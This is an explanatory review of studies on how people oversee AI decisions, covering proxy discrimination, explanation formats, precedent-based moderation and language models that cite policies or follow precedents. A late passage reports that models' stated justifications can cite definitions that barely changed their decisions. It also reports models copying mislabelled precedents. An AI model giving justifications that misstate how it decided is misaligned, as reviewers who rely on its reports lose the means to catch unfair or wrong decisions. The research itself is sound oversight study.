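Suppose the company forbids the expense system to treat women and men differently. If the system justified a refusal by the rule "refuse a taxi above 60 euros if a train was running and the employee is a woman", the reviewer would see the problem immediately. If the rule used "works part-time" instead, the reviewer might take it for a budget measure. But if 80 of the company's 200 women and 20 of its 200 men work part-time, the rule applies to 40 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men. Part-time work is then a proxy for sex, meaning a permitted criterion that stands in for a forbidden one, and the reviewer can't see that without the staff numbers.

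A pair of cases can expose unequal treatment without naming any criterion. If the system refused to pay for a woman's 95-euro taxi but paid for a man's identical ride on the same night, the reviewer has a reason to ask why. Two refused claims from women would not show her this difference. Even a carefully matched pair can mislead her. Suppose the woman works part-time and the system refuses claims from part-time workers. A man who matches her in everything but sex also works part-time, so the system would have refused him too. The reviewer needs to see a full-time man's claim to discover that working hours are a proxy for sex, and then she has to decide whether his hours justify the difference.

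### Perceived justice with similar cases

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested how justifications affect people's sense of justice. They invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, all unfavourable to the person concerned. In one, an insurer denies its cheapest premium to Sarah, who is 35 and drives 800 miles a month. The case-based justification cites Claire, a customer with a similar record who had an accident the following year. The other formats, none of which was an if-then rule, gave the influence of each input, the changes that would have led to a better outcome, or statistics about people in the same demographic groups.

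In one online experiment, 325 people saw either a single justification format throughout or no justification, and the format made little difference. In another, 65 people saw four companies turn down the same applicant, each with a different justification. Justifications that cited similar cases did worst. People thought the process was less fair and the factors less appropriate with these than with the format that listed changes, and in the loan scenario they also thought the outcome was less deserved.

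Some of the 19 interviewees argued, unprompted, that the precedent differed from the case at hand. One objected that Joel's poor performance after a promotion didn't mean Jing would perform badly, because something else could have affected Joel. That is a good objection to relying on one person's record, but it applies equally to fair and unfair decisions, and a reviewer who distrusts every precedent will override good refusals along with bad ones. Binns and colleagues did not compare fair decisions with unfair ones, so their experiments can't show whether similar cases help people tell them apart.

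### Fair and unfair predictions of reoffending

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) added a comparison between a more biased and a less biased model for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They trained one version on racially biased data from Broward County, Florida, and the other on the same data adjusted to reduce the bias. Each of 160 crowdworkers rated the fairness of six predictions from one version on a scale of 1 to 7. Each worker saw one of the four explanation formats from Binns's study, so about 20 people saw each combination of version and format. In two of the six cases, the model trained on the unadjusted data would have predicted the opposite for an otherwise identical defendant of the other race.

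People rated the adjusted model as fairer, and they rated the two predictions that depended on race as less fair than the other four, so they could tell fair from unfair predictions to some extent. The gap was largest when the justification stated that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been of the other race, and it was significantly larger than with feature influence (p = 0.02). Similar cases also produced a larger gap than feature influence, but not significantly (p = 0.07). Overall ratings were somewhat lower with similar cases than with the two formats that described the model as a whole, but these differences were not significant either (p = 0.06 and 0.08). Similar cases may have made people both more suspicious in general and slightly better at telling the predictions apart.

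The cases probably did not expose the racial bias itself, though. Where possible, the case-based format reported how many identical people in the data had reoffended, and race was one of the features that had to match. A black defendant's exact matches were all black, so participants could not compare them with a white defendant whom the model had treated differently. They could see that the evidence was thin. One participant complained that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 others, of whom little more than half had reoffended. The predictions that depended on race were all close calls, with an average model confidence of 52 percent, so weak evidence happened to coincide with unfairness. A reviewer who looks for weak evidence would miss an unfair norm that the system applies with confidence.

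About a third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral criterion, and the justifications that mentioned it did not alarm them. Researchers therefore can't simply take the majority's view as the correct answer, and the law doesn't always supply one either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer in the EU should follow non-discrimination law instead of the AI provider's statistical measure of fairness. The paper adds that this law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, which makes it hard to say when an overseer has relied on the AI too much.

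### Seeing a bias and following it

Ratings also don't show how people act when they suspect a decision is unfair. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The model used gender directly for some participants, while for the rest it used the applicant's college and counted a women's college against her. In the first ten cases, it predicted on-time repayment for three of five men and two of five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the weight the model gave each feature.

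| Effect of adding feature weights | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness, from 1 to 5 | fell by 0.89 | no significant change |
| Share of women predicted to repay | fell by 13 points | fell by 7 points |
| Share of men predicted to repay | no significant change | no significant change |
| Women's share divided by men's share | fell by 0.13 | fell by 0.10 |

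Showing the weights helped participants notice the forbidden criterion but not the proxy, as one would expect. Surprisingly, it also made decisions less equal in both groups, including the one that had noticed the bias. Some participants in the college groups adopted the model's assessment as their own, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

The weights also raised accuracy, by about 4 points with gender and 2 with college. But the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, which made anyone who adopted the bias more accurate. A company that checks its reviewers only by accuracy would have concluded that the weights were helping.

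After ten loans, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model had favoured men, and told some of the college groups which colleges were women's colleges. Those who had both this information and the feature weights then predicted repayment for 10 percentage points more of the women. Their decisions were still no more equal than those of people who had started with neither, so the information mainly undid the harm from the weights. One unpersuaded participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

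### More equal errors without better detection

Highlighting a suspicious feature can also push people in the opposite direction. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether 14 short biographies described professors or teachers. Everyone got the same AI recommendations, six of which were wrong in ways that fit gender stereotypes. Three women who were professors were labelled teachers, and three men who were teachers were labelled professors. One group saw no highlights, another saw job-related words highlighted, such as "research", and a third saw gender-related words highlighted, such as "she" or "husband".

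The average fairness rating was 3.53 out of 5 with job-related words highlighted and 2.54 with gendered words highlighted. The lower rating is reasonable as a judgment of the model, since a system that relies on pronouns will probably treat other people unfairly. But it didn't help people identify which of the 14 recommendations were wrong. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but they overrode correct advice as well as wrong advice. Accuracy was 59 percent without highlights, 57 percent with job-related words and 58 percent with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

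Even so, highlighting gendered words made the errors more equal. Without highlights, people mistook 41 percent of the women professors for teachers, but only 22 percent of the men. Highlighting gendered words cut this 19-point gap to about 10 points, because people made the mistake less often with women and more often with men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. If a company's gender gap shrinks after it introduces a new justification, that doesn't show that reviewers have become better at finding unfair decisions.

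### Recent studies of biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias and concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

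*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice that favoured some racial groups. The researchers based moderate levels of bias on those they had measured in real systems (University of Washington, 2025). In an article for Brookings, they conclude that people can't adequately identify and correct such bias.

According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates in each round, and four of the five were equally qualified. This gave them the right comparison for noticing bias, but they had to leave out at least one of the four equally qualified candidates each time, so a single choice would not look biased. The bias becomes visible only over many choices, and each participant made four, only two of them with biased advice.

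Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). On a measure of gender fairness, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them, compared with 0.813 for manual search. The review helped, but that doesn't show that recruiters recognised which recommendations were unfair, since Schoeffer's participants also narrowed a gender gap without finding more errors.

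The most encouraging result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). They had 48 people each make 8 parole decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. They measured each person's gap in accuracy between black and white candidates, whichever group it favoured. The gap averaged 27 points when people decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with both recommendations and charts.

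This decline may have nothing to do with the charts, because the gap shrinks with more decisions even if nobody is biased. For someone who is right 60 percent of the time whatever the candidate's race, the average gap by chance is roughly

gap = 0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

where n is the number of decisions per racial group. With 4, 8 and 16 decisions per group, that gives 28, 20 and 14 points, slightly more than the gaps in the experiment. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation beforehand found no significant distortion from the unequal numbers, but these figures leave almost nothing for the charts to explain. The charts also showed random numbers, not the bias of a real model, so there was no biased system for participants to detect. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would be a much better test.

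### Who chooses the cases and rules

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a selective justification can raise people's trust in a flawed system. The choice of cases matters even when nobody intends to mislead. Binns and colleagues wrote their similar cases by hand to fit the decisions. Dodge and colleagues had a program count every identical case. For 16 percent of the test data, most of the identical people had done the opposite of what the model predicted. For 24 percent, which may include some of the same predictions, the identical people were split almost evenly. Someone choosing a single case could have found one that supported the model for nearly all of these predictions.

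Whoever chooses a rule has similar power. If most of the refused women work part-time, a rule about sex and a rule about working hours may fit the expense system's past refusals almost equally well. The reviewer will notice the bias if she sees the rule about sex, but probably not if she sees the one about working hours.

One remedy is to let the finance reviewer choose which cases to compare. A participant in the study by Goyal and colleagues did this unprompted. The AI had predicted that a woman would repay late, and the participant overrode it after noticing that it had predicted that a man with the same occupation would repay on time. The finance reviewer could search for men who took the same ride at the same hour, first with the same working hours as the woman and then with different ones. None of these experiments varied who chose the cases, so it is unclear how often reviewers would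 think of the right search. A single pair of decisions could also differ because of an ordinary mistake, so she would need the refusal rates for women and men across many similar rides before she could attribute the difference to the norm.

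## Moderators and raters deciding from precedents or from guidelines

A reviewer who picks her own comparison cases could also use them to decide the claim herself, then check her verdict against the AI system's. Online forum moderators already decide which comments to remove by consulting written guidelines and recalling how they handled similar comments. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested whether precedents or guidelines work better for people who reach their own verdicts.

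### From similar cases to a verdict

The first step of case law grounding is to find similar past cases. A program turns the text of each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the new case.

In the second step, a person marks each of the 15 past cases as a precedent or as not applying. A past case doesn't apply if it differs from the new one in a critical respect, so that the argument for the old decision no longer works. This is the same as distinguishing a case in law, except that the person doesn't have to state the difference.

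In the third step, the program adopts the most common outcome among the marked precedents. If two outcomes tie, it adopts the one with the precedent closest to the new case. If the person marked no precedents, it adopts the outcome of the closest of the 15 cases.

Suppose the program finds 15 earlier taxi claims for the employee who landed at 22:40. The reviewer sets aside ten, because those flights landed in the afternoon or no train was running, and marks the other five. The company paid three of them and refused two, so the verdict is to pay, even if she would have refused. Chen and Zhang call the precedents binding because the verdict has to follow from them, but lawyers use the word in a stricter sense. If one of the two refusals were the claim with the heavy equipment, it alone would force a refusal in Horty's result model, whereas here the verdict would still be to pay because the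 company paid most of the marked claims.

### Precedents against guidelines

The trial involved 35 members of three Reddit communities and 60 crowd workers. The Reddit members decided whether to keep or remove comments from their own community: r/Games, r/Coronavirus or r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask who was at fault in a personal conflict. The crowd workers rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. One group had seen toxic posts but never been targeted by them, and the other had also been targeted. A Reddit member's decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done. A crowd worker's rating counted as correct if it matched the rounded average rating from earlier raters with the same experience of toxic posts.

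Each person judged ten cases. Some ticked the written guidelines that applied and gave a verdict. The others saw 15 past cases for each new one and marked the precedents among them, from which the program derived a binding verdict. They also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to agree with the precedents they had marked.

| Group | Binding precedents against guidelines, people | Free verdicts against guidelines, people | Binding precedents against guidelines, language model |
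|---|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 points (p = 0.029) | not significant (p = 0.266) | +32.9 points (p = 0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 points (p = 0.045) | not significant (p = 0.458) | +23.9 points (p = 0.011) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (p = 0.721) | +20.0 points (p = 0.020) | +10.6 points (p = 0.229) |
| Toxicity, never a target | +16.7 points (p = 0.010) | not significant (p = 0.635) | +23.6 points (p = 0.004) |
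| Toxicity, been a target | +19.1 points (p = 0.019) | not significant (p = 0.360) | +20.8 points (p = 0.006) |

Binding precedents beat guidelines by 16 to 23 points in four of the five groups, but the evidence for each group is weak. The r/Coronavirus result comes from only ten comments, and at most one of the four gains for people would remain significant after a standard correction for running five tests. Still, similar gains in four groups are hard to attribute to chance.

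The language-model results are more reliable, because all four gains remain significant after the same correction. The model, a version of GPT-4, judged separately whether each past case was relevant, and the program then counted the outcomes as it did for people.

The comparison also gave precedents an advantage. Both groups of crowd workers got the same general instructions for rating toxicity, but each worker's precedents came with ratings from their own group. Workers couldn't learn from the instructions how people who have been targets rate differently from people who haven't. Arguably, this is what precedents are for, since a community's past decisions contain habits that nobody has written down.

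### Where the gain came from

The free verdicts came from the same people, who had just read the same 15 cases and marked the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these verdicts were not significantly better than those of people with guidelines. Reading similar cases therefore doesn't seem to have been enough. The gain appeared when the program derived the verdict from the precedents people had chosen. But Chen and Zhang don't report a direct test of binding against free verdicts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

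One plausible reason is that people are better at judging whether two comments are alike than at predicting what a group of moderators would do. Someone who finds a joke harmless may still see that it resembles three jokes the moderators removed. She may keep the joke because she likes it if she decides freely, but she has to remove it if the precedents are binding. A free toxicity rating also depends on what she means by a 3, whereas the precedents come with ratings from her group.

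The fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, shows the opposite pattern. Free verdicts beat guidelines by 20 points, while binding verdicts made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which would leave less for precedents to clarify. That might explain the result for binding verdicts, but it doesn't explain why free verdicts did so much better than guidelines.

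"Accuracy" here means agreement with the group's earlier decisions, which also supplied the precedents. If moderators had removed women's comments more readily than men's, binding precedents would tend to repeat that bias and still score well. Similarly, if most of the five taxi precedents predated the agreement to pay after 22:00, a binding verdict would repeat the outdated norm. A reviewer who knew about the agreement could correct that mistake only with a free verdict. Binding precedents can make decisions more consistent, which is useful when the old decisions were right.

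It is also unclear how much the people contributed. A program could skip the second step and let all 15 retrieved cases vote (a nearest-neighbour vote). Chen and Zhang plot this vote's accuracy as a reference line but do not report testing the marked precedents against it. If the plain vote did equally well, the marking would be unnecessary. The trial is therefore good evidence that past outcomes are informative, but much weaker evidence that people choose precedents well.

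Reviewers might not need to read 15 cases. Chen and Zhang simulated smaller sets by dropping the more distant precedents, and found no significant difference between one size and the next. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases in one toxicity group and five in r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten in r/Games. Accuracy was erratic with only one or three cases.

No participant in the trial reviewed an AI system's decision, so the results don't directly measure overreliance and can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR. A company could still borrow the method by having its finance reviewer mark precedents before seeing the AI's decision, then look again whenever the binding verdict differed from that decision. The order matters because a reviewer who has already read a refusal may find the claim more similar to past refused claims. The check would miss errors that the AI had learned from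 the same past claims.

### A vote that sends unfamiliar cases to people

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system that the social media company Xiaohongshu built on the nearest-neighbour vote. A model first summarises each post, keeping the riskiest passages word for word. The system then retrieves the 16 closest cases from a library of 40,000. Each case votes only if the new post meets that case's own similarity threshold, so the thresholds replace the person who marks a case as not applying. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human moderator.

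This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it leaves people with the posts that have no good precedent. They would need a guideline or their own judgment to decide those.

Staff can change the policy by changing the labels on past cases. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which got a different label after a policy change. Under both policies, the system did better than the alternatives they tried. In its best categories, about 87 percent of the posts it assigned belonged there, and it found about 90 percent of the posts that belonged.

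The finance department could adopt the 22:00 agreement in the same way, by relabelling every old refusal of a late taxi as a payment. A written rule would need only one edit, but here someone would have to find every old refusal, because any left unchanged would still count as a precedent for the old policy. The records would also no longer show what the company had originally decided.

### Definitions and examples in guidelines

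Written guidelines can also lead people to different verdicts on the same case. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate bias in news articles from 1 to 6. Everyone rated the same four kinds of bias, but the researchers randomly varied the definitions, all based on concepts from earlier research. For linguistic bias, the average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about loaded words, 3.40 when it was about grammar that hides who did something, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The differences were smaller for gender bias and very small for the other two kinds.

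Some people got longer definitions of the same concept, with more explanation and examples. Length had a detectable effect only for linguistic bias, and even there it was much smaller than the effect of the concept. So the concept a guideline defines seems to matter far more than how fully the guideline illustrates it. The choice of definition mostly affected the four language models in the study more than it affected people.

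Raters with the same definition did not come close to agreement either. They scored 0.39 overall on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, with scores ranging from 0.56 for political bias to 0.11 for gender bias. Similarly, two finance reviewers who read "the same route" in the same travel policy may still disagree about the suburban train.

However, examples can narrow what people think of. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets of test questions written by crowd workers. On average, 73 percent of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one pattern, such as beginning with "how long", and so did about 60 percent of the questions in the finished dataset.

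The workers might have used those patterns anyway, so Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples in the instructions.

| Task | Pattern | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Whom or what a text refers to | "what is the name" | 8% | 32% |

We can only guess whether the effect carries over to judging cases, because only ten people took part and they were writing questions, which leaves much more room for imitation. If it does, a travel policy whose three examples are all airport taxis might leave a reviewer unsure whether the rule covers a taxi from a ferry terminal, much as unfamiliar-looking objects slowed people down in the experiments by Hahn and colleagues. A program that retrieves precedents picks new examples for each case instead of using a fixed set, but it can only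 pick from cases the company has already decided.

### Writing the missing cases in advance

When no past decision is close enough, people can invent a case and decide it. The University of Washington project that Caputo discusses was designed for this. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 33 questions that someone might ask an AI system about the law, and held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. In one question, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asked for a legal strategy. The experts said a suitable answer depended on where the company operated, whether minors played the games, what kind of data it collected, what its terms of service said and whether its advertisers also collected data.

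In a language model's variants of this question, the advertisers collect no data, collect it but keep it to themselves, or share it with the company. For each version, members of the public rate five ways an AI could respond:

- warn that the question breaks the content policy
- refuse and recommend a professional
- give general advice
- give a specific answer with facts
- ask a follow-up question

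They rate how appropriate each response is and how likely it is to harm them or someone else who asks the same thing. They can also edit a case that makes no sense. Feng and colleagues expect a case to be a poor precedent if it lacks key details or if people don't care much about the outcome.

The paper proposes this process but doesn't test whether the resulting cases improve decisions. Feng and colleagues present it as a complement to Constitutional AI and other methods that start from general principles, so the repository would supplement written policies. The finance department could do the same for "the same route" by having managers decide invented claims in which the train stops 2, 5, 8 and 12 kilometres from the hotel. Reviewers would then have a precedent near the boundary before the first real dispute, although whether the last bus still runs may matter more than the distance.

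### Detailed rules against past decisions in newer models

A more recent study, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), found no advantage for past cases when language models moderated posts from the social network Bluesky. Some runs gave the models Bluesky's policy, which mixes definitions of each kind of violation with reasons for moderating, and detailed rules from a moderation tool that Bluesky uses. Other runs replaced the reasons and detailed rules with past moderation decisions.

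The models' F1 scores combine the share of flagged posts that were real violations with the share of violations that the model flagged. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with past decisions. Only about 27 of those posts were violations, too few to detect a modest difference. Openly available models, such as those in the Qwen family, generally did better with the policy. Every model did better with the detailed rules than with only the bare definitions, largely because models with only the definitions flagged far too many posts.

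The two studies disagree less than it appears, because they defined the correct answer differently. Chen and Zhang took it from past decisions, which favours precedents, while Majumdar and colleagues read each post themselves and applied Bluesky's categories, which favours the written policy. Majumdar and colleagues also disagreed with about 16 percent of the past Bluesky decisions they checked, so some of the precedents were probably wrong by their standard. Before a company compares the two formats, it has to decide whether a correct decision is one that matches the policy or one that matches what experienced staff have been doing.

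The choice of past cases mattered too. The models did best with typical examples of each kind of violation and much worse with the posts most similar to the one being judged. Bluesky had already flagged all of those similar posts. The models also saw ten safe posts, but a harmless joke would still have appeared alongside the rude jokes it most resembled, and the models did flag too many posts as rude. In Chen and Zhang's trial, by contrast, the program retrieved both kept and removed comments.

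### When a language model cites a provision

A few recent studies have looked at people who see a language model cite a written norm. The clearest is *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026). Its 450 participants in Germany looked through a social media feed with two illegal posts and chose the provision of German law that each post broke. One third got no help. For another third, an AI highlighted one provision and gave a short reason, which is a rule-based justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. The AI was right about one post and wrong about the other.

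| | One provision with a reason | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

The 28-point gap when the AI was wrong is large and highly significant, while the difference when it was right could be due to chance. The gap is more striking because the second format was also biased towards the wrong provision, presenting the strongest arguments for it. People benefited most from the second format when the wrong provision was closely related to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. With either format, they caught irrelevant provisions more often than closely related ones.

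These tests compare the two kinds of AI help with each other, so they don't show whether citing a single provision was worse than no help. The formats also differed in two ways, and part of the gain may have come from not highlighting anything.

Which format gives more correct decisions overall depends on how often the AI errs. Taking the percentages at face value, the single provision gives more once the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, people would choose correctly in about 85 of 100 cases with the single provision and 82 with the arguments. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would then pick the single provision, even though people using it would let through twice as many of the AI's errors as people shown the arguments.

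Neither format improved the reasons people wrote, compared with no help, even though their choices differed. As with the federal judges, the quality of the decisions was separate from the quality of the explanations.

It can be hard to judge whether a cited clause supports a decision. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to quote the policy passages behind their decisions. When the models disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better and which was better supported. Their agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect (kappa of 0.27 and 0.25), although the research team had agreed well when labelling posts in general. For example, one model called a crude remark about Christ intolerant, the other called it rude, and each could quote a passage that fitted.

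The clause may also have had little effect on the decision. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied how AI systems moderate slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Giving the models explicit definitions changed how they justified their decisions more than how they made them. A reviewer who reads the definition in the justification could easily conclude that the model had applied it.

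Links to sources may protect people from an AI's wrong answers better than explanations do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits the view that people need something they can check. But sources can also mislead people, as in the study by Chanda and colleagues, where most physicians gave up a correct diagnosis when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

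### Past cases with the wrong outcome

Language models that decide from precedents can follow a wrong one very closely. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases nearly identical to the request. In one request, a player wanted a refund for a game after an update removed the mode for playing with friends. She had bought it 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than 2 hours of play and left other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund all six times when the three past requests were recorded as refused. When the researchers changed only those recorded outcomes to approvals, it approved the refund all six times.

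They repeated this with 65 requests under nine policies and also varied the facts of the past cases. Some sets of facts called for approval under the policy and others for refusal.

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Facts called for approval | Facts called for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% of requests approved | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Refused | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Recording the past cases as approved instead of refused raised approval of the new request by about 42 points on average. But when the facts of the past cases clearly justified approval, the model approved the new request less often, perhaps because it looked weaker by comparison. The model approved 55.1 percent of requests when it saw no past cases, and fewer when it saw correctly approved ones. The facts had a similar effect on new requests that human annotators would have approved, so the model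 wasn't just getting stricter with undeserving requests.

Changing the recorded outcomes of past cases moved approval by 43 points when the cases were near-copies of the request being judged, but by only about 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

The study didn't test whether a human reviewer would notice such a mistake. In the game example, the model's stated reason for approving the refund was that it had accepted the same complaint in similar past cases. This explanation is probably faithful, since the recorded outcomes did change the decision. A reviewer who looked up the three cases would find them recorded as approvals, and would have to compare their facts with the policy to catch the mistake. One customer wanted to return in-game currency, which the policy excludes; another had been banned for cheating, which also ruled out a refund; and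 a third had bought the game 200 days earlier.

A company could have a model decide each past case again from its facts before using it as a precedent. Yao and colleagues tried this after flipping a quarter of the stored outcomes at random. The wrong outcomes shifted decisions by about 18 points without the check and by no more than about 6 with it. But the check fell short of its target on the measure they had chosen beforehand, partly because the checking model also made mistakes. The model also could not detect an unwritten change of policy. If it re-decided last November's 80-euro taxi fare under the old travel rule, it would relabel the company's correct payment as a refusal.
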